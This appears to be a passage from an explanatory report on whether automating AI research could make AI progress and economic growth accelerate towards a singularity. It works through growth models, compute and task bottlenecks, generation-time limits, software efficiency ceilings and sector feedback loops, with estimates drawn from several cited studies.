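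This affects r as well as s. If the same design becomes more valuable in larger training runs, measured efficiency can rise without a new discovery, because companies buy more chips. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, the measured efficiency of a series of ever larger modern models rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. This is one reason published estimates of r may be too high for a fixed supply of chips.

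It also makes new methods harder to find, as Josephson's results suggested, because an improvement that matters at large scale might help a small model only modestly or even make it worse. Small gains may also combine poorly. Multiplying the separate gains from the improvements they tested predicts a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but combining the improvements gave only a 7.9-fold advantage. Thousands of AI researchers finding small improvements in parallel could run into the same problem.

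However, the extrapolation is very long. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the results are sensitive to the fitted slope for LSTMs. The study covers inventions only up to 2023, so it omits recent advances in reinforcement learning. The results also do not imply that progress on today's chips would be as slow as it was in small models. A company whose supply of chips stopped growing now would still have enormous computers and could get the full large-scale benefit of any new design it found. It would lose only the gains from making those computers larger.

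### Stretching a fixed supply of chips

The main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient and could keep doing so on fixed hardware.

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in A reduces the computing power needed for a useful experiment by q per cent. The effective supply of experimental computing power is then A^q·C, while AI labour grows in proportion to A. If q is 1, both inputs double whenever A doubles, so research effort does too. The pass-through s is then 1 whatever σ is, and acceleration requires only r above 1. If q is below 1 and the inputs are complements, the effective supply of experimental computing power grows more slowly than AI labour, and s falls towards q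 instead of zero. With r at 1.6, progress would keep accelerating if q were above 0.625.

The disagreement is therefore largely about q. If a language model of fixed ability is good enough for testing ideas, the computing power needed for experiments falls as fast as that needed for training, and q is close to 1. If the models used in experiments have to keep pace with the leading model, q is zero. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm then makes the experimental and leading models more powerful by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that q is low for new model designs. It may be higher for improvements that work equally well at every scale, but those have contributed much less.

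More or better AI labour could also get more out of each experiment by planning tests more carefully, dropping unpromising ideas before running them, or extrapolating from smaller tests. If researchers could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many. But a fixed gain raises only k, and m rises only if the gain keeps growing as AI improves. The gains from selecting experiments better eventually run out. If one experiment in ten is useful today, perfect selection would make the chips ten times as productive, and better judgement couldn't raise that further.

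Limits on parallel research would remain even if chips were plentiful. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts and combine the results. In this report's terms, λ would fall as the number of AI researchers rose. The paper still says that automated research would probably produce an explosion in technology.

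### The tasks that AI can't do

Unautomated tasks can limit research in the same way as a shortage of chips. Suppose a project requires someone to write code, interpret results and choose the next experiment. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes as long as the other two steps.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti develop this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, every task is essential and σ, now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. They call such tasks weak links. Even if output on all tasks but one were infinite, total output would still be finite, because the remaining task would limit it.

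They find support for this in American economic history. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. By this estimate, most of that growth came from moving more tasks to machines. The figure is preliminary and depends on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", because they used an AI research tool to judge which tasks businesses automated each year.

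How much a weak link matters depends on how much of the work it covers. Tadepalli derives the ceiling for AI research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, human researchers can raise total effort to at most

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what they would achieve alone. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 4-fold when AI does half the tasks, 100-fold when it does 90 per cent and 10,000-fold when it does 99 per cent. Part of the gain comes from people moving to the remaining work. When AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, each of the others gets ten times as many people. If research needed all tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), this would be the only gain and the ceiling would be 10-fold.

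For any fixed α, s eventually falls to zero. But AI keeps learning new tasks, which raises the ceiling. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a model of linked research sectors that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough.

Tadepalli's formula shows how fast that is. Suppose that each 1 per cent improvement in A shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. The ceiling then rises by μ/(1−σ) per cent, while AI labour on fixed hardware grows by 1 per cent. In the long run, research effort grows at the slower of these two rates, so s is the smaller of 1 and μ/(1−σ). With λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, m stays above 1 if μ exceeds 0.3125. That means each doubling of efficiency would have to automate about a fifth of the tasks that still needed people. If it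 automated only an eighth, μ would be about 0.2, s would fall to about 0.4 and m to about 0.8.

Automating more tasks isn't enough by itself, because if AI ran no more efficiently, the company would have to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli therefore estimates how fast the ceiling and the efficiency of running AI each grow relative to research effort. Both ratios must be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates how quickly the ceiling rises using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. The resulting ratio is 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22), compared with only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52)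 for efficiency.

In 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, both ratios exceeded 1, though he does not regard this figure as the probability that acceleration will happen. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations. On these figures, slow growth in the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run is more likely to stop the acceleration than unautomated tasks are.

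The conclusion depends on AI being able to do every research task shorter than its time horizon. Some short tasks may stay difficult for AI, such as recognising which of two ideas is worth a month of work. The calculation also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task. If 1 per cent of tasks could never be automated, the exponent would eventually fall below 1, although with σ at 0.5 research effort could first rise by up to 10,000-fold. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it would make even fast automation less effective.

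### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts, in which m exceeds 1 only temporarily, are likely. They give a simple example of how one could end.

Suppose that training a model takes two processes whose computing costs add up. If A1 and A2 are their efficiencies, overall efficiency is given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI improves only A2. Let e be the share of the total cost that comes from the process with efficiency A2. A 1 per cent improvement in A2 raises overall efficiency by e per cent, so the benefit shrinks as that process gets cheaper. If AI does all the research on it, with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the exponent for overall efficiency works out as

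m = 2.8 − 1.5/e

If e were always 1, m would be 1.3, as with full automation on fixed hardware. The table starts with e at 95 per cent.

| Improvement in A2 | Overall improvement | m | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| 8-fold | 5.9-fold | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| 16-fold | 9.1-fold | 0.04 | 0.84 |
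| 32-fold | 12.5-fold | −1.23 | 0.52 |

Overall efficiency can never rise more than 20-fold, because the process that AI doesn't improve made up 5 per cent of the original cost. But m falls below 1 much earlier, after a 3.3-fold gain, when that process accounts for only a sixth of the remaining cost. Growth would peak at 18 per cent above its starting rate, but an observer who measured m at the start and assumed it was constant would predict a singularity.

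A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves reaches a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and least where it takes many, as with new model designs. Early acceleration would therefore be an unreliable guide to later progress. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to transformers alone produced 72 per cent of the gain in training efficiency, again on a logarithmic scale. AI could rapidly use up the gains that are easy to verify while new model designs, historically the largest source of progress, still required big experiments. If AI later became good at that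 work too, progress could accelerate again.

A temporary spurt could still be large. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, expect acceleration through software to fizzle out eventually, but they give it about a 60 per cent chance of first compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates from chips and software combined, so software alone would have to make up for the missing growth in chips.

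## Can growth run to infinity if each round of improvement takes time?

Growth can reach infinity only if the rounds keep getting shorter, with no lower limit. In the growth equation, an improvement in A speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before the improvement can help with the next one. The generation time is the length of one complete round. If it can't fall below some minimum, growth could still become extremely fast, but A stays finite at every date, even if r·s is far above 1.

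### Faster than exponential, but always finite

Even with instantaneous feedback, accelerating growth doesn't have to reach infinity. Ord shows this by replacing k·A^m with a general function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). Gaining a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) is always positive, growth has a singularity exactly when this integral is finite. For the power law, the integral gives the usual formula for t* when m is above 1 and is infinite otherwise.

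Some functions lie between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = k·A·log(A)

The proportional growth rate, k·log(A), rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A·log A), which determines how long A takes to reach a given level, is log(log A). This also rises without limit, so A does not reach infinity in finite time. Log A grows exponentially, which makes A the exponential of an exponential.

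Suppose k is 0.1 per year and A starts at 10, so it initially grows at 23 per cent a year. It reaches 100 after 7 years, 10,000 after 14 and 100 million after 21. The growth rate doubles every 7 years, but A is finite at every date. Raising the logarithm in the equation to any power above 1 brings the singularity back, although with a power of 1.01 it would be almost a thousand years away.

Ord suggests how such an equation could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log(A) because researchers learn a little from one another, their total contribution is proportional to A·log(A). He admits this case is narrow, since even slightly rising difficulty could push growth back below exponential. Growth that accelerates without a singularity becomes much more likely when the model includes generation time.

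### Progress in rounds

A continuous equation works well when rounds are short. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which a smooth curve can approximate. But AI research has feedback loops that take months or years.

Roodman's toy economy starts at one unit and in each generation adds the square of its current level. After one generation it has 2 units, and then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after a single generation, when the stepwise economy has only doubled. The stepwise economy never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of generations pass before any given date and each one adds a finite amount.

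However, the generations could get shorter. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let Aₙ be the level of A after n rounds. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

To prove this, first suppose the sum of the generation times is infinite. Then only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If Aₙ never passes some level, A can't pass it either. Now suppose the sum is a finite number t∞ and Aₙ eventually passes every level. For any level, the round that takes A past it ends before t∞. A therefore passes every finite level before t∞, so it has a finite-time singularity.

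Ord calls the requirement that the generation times have a finite sum the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Generation times can approach zero and still have an infinite sum. This happens if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. But if round n takes 1/n^1.01 times as long as the first, the total is about 101 times the length of the first round.

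The two conditions are independent, so larger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If round n takes time 1/n, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A, but reducing the time to 1/n^1.01 produces one even if round n adds only 1/n to A. Ord writes that singular growth is "more about reducing the generation time" than about how much each round contributes.

In the toy economy, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Output doubles once in the first generation and almost eleven times in the fifth. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but it can't show that a singularity is coming.

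### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple model in 1985 in which the rounds do shrink fast enough. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems then take over the research. When computers become twice as fast, so do the researchers running on them. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total is

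2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed is infinite.

In Solomonoff's model, the gain per round is always one doubling. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even with much smaller gains. If generation n of the machines is n² times as fast as the first, its round takes 1/n² as long, and all the rounds together take about 1.6 times as long as the first. If it is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite. The borderline is close to n·log(n).

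The example assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research. With λ = 1 and the β of about 0.19 from Bloom and colleagues' chip data, each doubling would take 57 per cent as long as the last, and the singularity would come after 4.7 years instead of 4. Rising difficulty alone would therefore barely delay it. Ord sees other obstacles, including the capital needed to produce chips, physical limits on computing, and the time it takes a factory to start making a new generation of chips.

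Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The table gives computing speed as a multiple of its starting level.

| Year | No minimum | Three-month minimum | Human research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 5.7 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 8 |

The first two columns of results are identical until year 3.75. After that, rounds with the three-month minimum can't get any shorter, so growth becomes exponential, with four doublings a year. This is eight times the pace of human research, but the pace no longer increases.

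Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. Some feedback loops are long. For example, developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Other loops take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that manages its own work. But if the underlying model doesn't change, he expects the gains from the fastest loops to run out quickly.

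He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, it levels off as A approaches a ceiling.

Growth returns to exponential only if each round brings the same percentage gain. If each round added a fixed amount, growth would be linear. If a larger AI workforce could achieve a bigger percentage gain in every round, growth would keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity.

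### A fixed delay removes the singularity

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a separate proof and a different kind of model. Improvements arrive continuously, but each one takes a time D to deploy. The AI workforce at time t therefore depends on the technology that existed at t − D, while the difficulty of further research depends on the current technology:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·A(t−D)^λ

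Writing B for A^β turns this into

dB/dt = C·B(t−D)^r

where C is a constant and r is λ/β. During the first period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from before the start. Those values are finite, so B is still finite at the end of the period. The same argument applies to the next period, and to every one after it. Any date comes after a finite number of periods, so B and A are always finite, however large r is. Li and colleagues also prove that there is no singularity in a version where improvements arrive at random times.

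If r is above 1, A instead grows as the exponential of an exponential, and in the long run log A grows by a factor of r over each delay D. For r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. If A had risen 100-fold by some late date, then 6.4 months later it would have risen roughly 10,000-fold in total.

The delay also has a large effect early on. With the values that gave a singularity after 16.65 months, and A constant until the loop starts, a three-month delay means that A reaches only about 10 times its starting level by month 16.65 and about 50 times after two years. Steady exponential growth at the same initial rate, with no delay, would have reached 13 times and 40 times the starting level, so the acceleration takes well over a year to make up for the late start.

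Growth keeps accelerating here, unlike in the example with a three-month minimum, because a larger workforce gets more done during each delay. That assumption is doubtful if the workforce has to share a fixed supply of chips.

Li and colleagues' proof doesn't cover systems that also have a feedback channel with no delay. If AI could improve its own tools and use them at once, and that loop alone met the condition r·s > 1, growth would again reach infinity in finite time. But writing and testing a new tool takes some time, so this loop would have a delay too.

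### What a measured exponent can't show

An exponent above 1 over a limited range of A doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If its growth rate kept rising linearly, A would equal e^(0.05·t²), with t in months. It would rise more than 1,000-fold in the first year but never become infinite.

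A power law fitted to the early data would wrongly predict a singularity. Between months 1 and 3, the growth rate triples while A rises by 49 per cent, which gives an m of about 3.7 and a singularity just over five weeks after month 3. This exponent is correct as an average over those two months, but a forecast that holds it constant fails because m keeps falling towards 1 as A rises.

An exponent below 1 doesn't rule out a singularity either. Suppose that progress follows

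dA/dt = √A + A²/1,000,000

starting from A = 1. The first term might represent human research and the second a feedback loop that is weak at first. Until A reaches 1,000, at about time 61, the local exponent stays between 0.5 and 0.55, so growth looks much slower than exponential. But the squared term eventually takes over, and A reaches infinity at about time 240.

Both examples work because a singularity depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, including levels that nobody has observed. In the power-law model, one exponent describes all of them, so measuring m at any level is enough. But the single exponent is an assumption, and data from a limited range can't confirm it. Better measurements would reduce the noise that makes acceleration hard to detect, but they wouldn't show whether the same exponent holds beyond the observed range.

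Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity and one below 1 as limited evidence against. He would also look at how the exponent is changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

### Does it matter that growth stays finite?

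One reply is that the distinction matters little in practice, because a limited acceleration could still compress years of progress into months. Ord accepts this and warns that his result doesn't mean AI research is safe or its pace manageable.

The version of Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum supports this reply. Growth in that version ends up eight times as fast as under human research, so each year brings eight years of progress at the human rate. Anyone preparing for the first 3.75 years would face the same growth with or without a singularity.

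But if the shortest possible round took a year instead of three months, growth would settle at only twice the pace of human research. When each round brings the same percentage gain, the greatest possible speed-up is the length of the original round divided by the length of the shortest one. This ratio is more useful than the date of a singularity for forecasting the speed of AI progress.

### How short could training runs become?

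Training is one of the slowest parts of the loop. In Forethought's 2025 report, Eth and Davidson note that the main training phase of the most powerful models can take several months. If each generation can build only a somewhat better successor, and every successor needs a long training run, progress could slow dramatically.

They answer that better algorithms can also shorten training. Suppose a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If every run is somewhat shorter than the last, they argue, training times could eventually approach zero. AI could also improve without full retraining, through better tools or short rounds of fine-tuning. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

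Davidson estimates how much retraining slows acceleration in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. His central guess is that, without retraining, AI software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double a sixth time so that training runs also become half as long, and acceleration therefore takes about 20 per cent longer.

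In the growth equation, m − 1 is one divided by the number of doublings needed, so retraining lowers m from 1.2 to about 1.17. By this calculation, retraining could never bring m down to 1, but this assumes that training runs can be shortened indefinitely by spreading the work across more chips.

The delay is longer if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson also built a simple model in which AI takes over research when software efficiency is already doubling about once a month. The table gives the time until the model reaches infinity.

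| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concludes that if training runs initially take about three months, an explosion is unlikely to finish in under 10 months unless improvements that don't need retraining turn out to be large. Growth in the model can reach infinity because there is no minimum time for each round of improvement. Half of the chips are used to search for better algorithms and the other half to train the AI continuously, so each improvement begins to help almost at once.

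Ord expects training times to stop falling at some finite limit. This is compatible with Davidson's estimate of the delay, because the limit might not matter for a long time. Suppose training runs start at 100 days, can't take less than a week, and halve in length with every six doublings of software efficiency. They would reach the limit after about 23 doublings, when progress would be about 14 times as fast as at the start and software about 8 million times as efficient. Software efficiency might hit its own ceiling before that.

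### How high is the ceiling on software efficiency?

There is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, however good the software. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much room for improvement would remain when AI first automates all AI research. They measure improvement by training efficiency, meaning how capable a model developers can train with a given amount of computing.

They first compare human learning with AI training. A person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and they assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take about 10²⁸. Human learning would then be about 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that it is between 100 and a million times as efficient.

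Next, they estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible. The largest factor is that human lives are too short to learn from enough data. If the brain followed the same rule as language models for balancing size and data, more data could make its training 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. Together with four smaller factors, these give a total gain of about 10⁴ to 10¹⁴. They lower the upper end to 10¹⁰, partly because some of the gains may overlap.

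Multiplying the two ranges puts the ceiling between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times the efficiency of the first fully automated researcher. The computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so gains of this size would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate. Davidson and Houlden say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. They also point out that such gains would far exceed anything on record. The largest they cite is about 100-fold over three years, for training a model equivalent to GPT-2.

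In their model, the ceiling slows progress long before software reaches it. The returns ratio r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Because r already accounts for a fixed supply of chips, progress accelerates while r is above 1. If r starts at their central value of 1.2, it drops to 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in doublings. If the ceiling is 10¹¹ times the starting level, training efficiency will have risen about 70-fold by then. If r starts at 3.6, the top of their range, progress accelerates for almost three quarters of the distance.

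They ran the model many times with values drawn from their ranges. From these simulations, they estimated about a 60 per cent chance of compressing three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing ten years into one. The chance of compressing three years of progress into four months was about 40 per cent, and the chance of compressing ten years into four months was about 10 per cent.

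Most of the speed-up in the central case comes from automation itself. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI would replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect software progress to immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a central value of 8. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, an eightfold speed-up alone would produce about four years of AI progress in the first year. With their central values, the feedback loop would then raise the pace by less than a third before r fell to 1.

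So the 60 per cent estimate depends mainly on the size of a single large jump in research labour, and hardly at all on hyperbolic growth. It would be too high if earlier AI systems had already found the easiest improvements, or if chips limited research more than the model allows. Compressing ten years of progress into one depends much more on the feedback loop. According to Davidson and Houlden, the ceiling on software would have to be more than 10¹⁰ times the starting level, and returns would have to stay favourable until software was close to that ceiling. They expect that compressing 30 years into one would need a ceiling of about 10³⁰ times the starting level, or an entirely new approach to AI.

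Adding retraining to the model barely changed the results, but that version also lets training runs become ever shorter. Ord adds that progress could stop well below the limits of software. Even the best possible neural network might be far less efficient than some other design, and an AI system might lack data on skills that people have never written down.

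## Would faster AI research make the whole economy's output accelerate?

Faster AI research would make the whole economy's output accelerate only if better AI kept raising output well beyond the software industry. A laboratory could double the efficiency of its algorithms every few months while farms, hospitals and building sites produced little more than before. In standard growth models, output accelerates once machines can do most of the work in both production and research. So far, businesses report that AI has had almost no effect on their productivity.

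### Automating production

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that goes back to the spinning jenny and the steam engine. They start from a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Production consists of many tasks, and once a task has been automated, a machine can do it instead of a worker. If machines do a share b of the tasks, output is

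Y = A·K^b·L^(1−b)

If people always invest the same share of output and the whole economy's technology grows at the rate g, output per person eventually grows at g/(1−b), where b is the share of tasks that machines do. This is faster than g because better technology raises output, some of the extra output is invested in new machines, and those machines raise output again. With g at 1 per cent a year, output per person eventually grows by 1.5 per cent a year if machines do a third of the tasks, 3 per cent if they do two thirds and 10 per cent if they do nine tenths.

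Each of these growth rates is constant, so automating production makes growth faster but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Even if machines did every task and technology kept growing at a steady rate, output would grow as the exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date.

Zeira's model also conflicts with history. It implies that growth and capital's share of income should both rise as automation spreads, but they were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that businesses may invent new tasks for people as quickly as they automate old ones. Aghion and colleagues offer another explanation, based on Baumol's cost disease. Industries with rapid productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard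 to improve".

Almost complete automation is compatible with ordinary growth in Aghion and colleagues' version of the model, where tasks are complements (the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1). If σ is 0.5 and businesses automate 1 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, output per person eventually grows by 2 per cent a year, even if nothing else improves. Machines end up doing nearly everything, but in Aghion and colleagues' example workers still earn about two thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

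### Automating research as well

Acceleration becomes more likely when machines also produce ideas. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives the condition for a singularity in this case. Suppose the number of human researchers is fixed and machines do a share a of research tasks, so that 1 per cent more capital raises research effort by a per cent. In the long run, a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises capital by 1/(1−b) per cent. The pass-through s is therefore a/(1−b), and the condition r·s > 1 becomes

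r·a/(1−b) > 1

If machines do no research, a is zero and the loop is broken, however much of production they do.

In Jones's worked example, machines do half of the tasks in production and half in research, and β is 0.5. If λ is 1, then r and r·s are both 2, which is well above the threshold. If capital adjusted to output immediately, the exponent m for technology would be 1.5. But capital takes time to build up, so m is 1.25 in the long run. At any given growth rate, the singularity is then twice as far away as it would be with immediate adjustment.

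The economist Phil Trammell found an error in the original proof of this result and supplied a correct one. Jones suspected that a simpler proof existed, and in December 2025 he asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for one, which produced the proof in his note. That proof also covers depreciation. Machines wear out in proportion to their number, but the feedback grows faster than that, so depreciation can't prevent the singularity.

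The example's r of 2 is much higher than the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for the US economy. If r is 0.32 and machines do a third of the tasks in production, automating all research gives an r·s of only 0.48. Technology would eventually grow about twice as fast as it would if the number of human researchers grew with the population, but automating research alone would not make it accelerate.

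### How much of production would machines have to do?

When machines do all the research, Jones's condition reduces to Erdil and Besiroglu's, r + b > 1. If people still do some of the research, the threshold for b is higher, as the table shows for r = 0.32.

| Share of research done by machines | b must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.68 |
| 50 per cent | 0.84 |
| 25 per cent | 0.92 |
| 5 per cent | 0.98 |

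Erdil and Besiroglu argue that b could be close to 1 if AI could flexibly replace people in most work. They rely on what economists call the replication argument, that duplicating every factory, machine and worker should double output. Society can't build more workers today, but it could build more AI systems. If b were exactly 1, any r above zero would satisfy the condition. How completely AI can replace labour would then matter much more than exactly how hard it is to find ideas.

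Growth could also become very fast without accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive if world output rises by more than 30 per cent in a year. They calculate what it would take to reach that rate with no technological progress at all, if society used part of its output to build AI workers. If S is the share of output that people save and invest, the cost of an AI worker must be below

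S^(10/7) × $150,000

To estimate the cost of an AI worker, they assume that it needs as much computing as a human brain, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. This costs about $15,000 at the hardware prices they use. Explosive growth then requires a saving rate of at least 20 per cent, which is in line with past rates in Western countries. At $30,000 per worker, the required rate is about 32 per cent, and at $150,000 people would have to save everything they produced.

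In this calculation, output grows at a constant rate, so m is 1 and there is no singularity. Still, growth of 30 per cent a year would double the economy about every two and a half years. Investment delays of a few years lower the growth rate only slightly. The calculation's weakest assumption is that software could make a brain's worth of computing as productive as an average American worker, including at physical jobs.

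Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against high confidence in this estimate, partly because it relies on growth models in conditions far outside those in which economists have tested them.

### Research sectors that help one another

The value of r differs widely between fields, and most estimates for AI software are above 1. Davidson and colleagues therefore model research as a network of sectors instead of using a single r for the whole economy. In their model, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips help researchers improve software, which in turn helps chip designers.

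Purely as an illustration, suppose the two sectors affect each other as follows.

| | Software improves by 1 per cent | Chips improve by 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the pace of software progress | +0.8 per cent | +0.3 per cent |
| Change in the pace of chip progress | +0.3 per cent | +0.8 per cent |

The pace of progress means dA/dt, the absolute improvement per year. If only software or only chips improved, that sector would have an exponent m of 0.8, so its percentage growth rate would decline. But if both improve by 1 per cent, the pace in each sector rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per cent. When the two grow together, each therefore follows the growth equation with m = 1.1 and heads for a singularity.

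These four numbers form a feedback matrix, and 1.1 is its dominant eigenvalue. When a matrix scales a set of numbers without changing their proportions, as it does with equal improvements in this example, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue. In Davidson and colleagues' framework, growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue is above 1, regardless of the number of sectors.

For growth to accelerate, the two sectors have to help each other. With 0.8 on the diagonal, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.8 plus the square root of the product of the two cross-effects. If chips still help software by 0.3 but software helps chips by only 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.97 and growth slows. If software doesn't help chips at all, the eigenvalue is 0.8, the same as if the sectors were separate.

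Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output finances further research. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years.

The simulation assumes this level of automation, so the six years are how long the feedback would take, not a forecast of when AI will be able to do all software research.

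The wait is short partly because software is already improving fast. Under the basic growth equation, if efficiency starts by growing fourfold a year, an exponent of only 1.12 gives a singularity in six years. An exponent of 1.04 would delay it to 18 years, and one slightly below 1 would prevent it. A small error in estimating the strength of any important link could therefore change when the model predicts a singularity, or whether it predicts one at all.

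### Output that pays for more chips

Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue test to AI companies. More capable AI raises output, output pays for more chips, and the chips produce more capable AI. Unlike the loop in which AI improves its own software, this one doesn't depend on getting more and more out of a fixed supply of chips.

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises output by w per cent, and computing power accounts for a share c of research spending. If additional training compute improves AI as much as better algorithms do, and data are left aside, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

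r·s + w + r·c·w > 1

The first term is the familiar loop within research. The w on its own is the effect of buying more computing power for training, which can improve AI even if the algorithms stay the same. The last term is the effect of buying more chips for research.

With their rough values of 1 for r and 0.59 for r·s, and assuming computing power makes up two thirds of research spending, the condition holds if w is above about 0.25. This means doubling algorithmic efficiency has to raise output by more than about 19 per cent.

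The answer may depend on whether "output" means the world's output or one company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year and training compute grew 4.5-fold, revenue rose by about 0.42 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in their product. Using 0.42 for w brings the left side of the condition to about 1.3, above the threshold.

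That calculation probably overstates the feedback. It attributes all the growth in revenue to better AI, although companies also hired salespeople and bought chips to serve more customers. Investors pay for most of the laboratories' spending, so budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as on revenue from current models.

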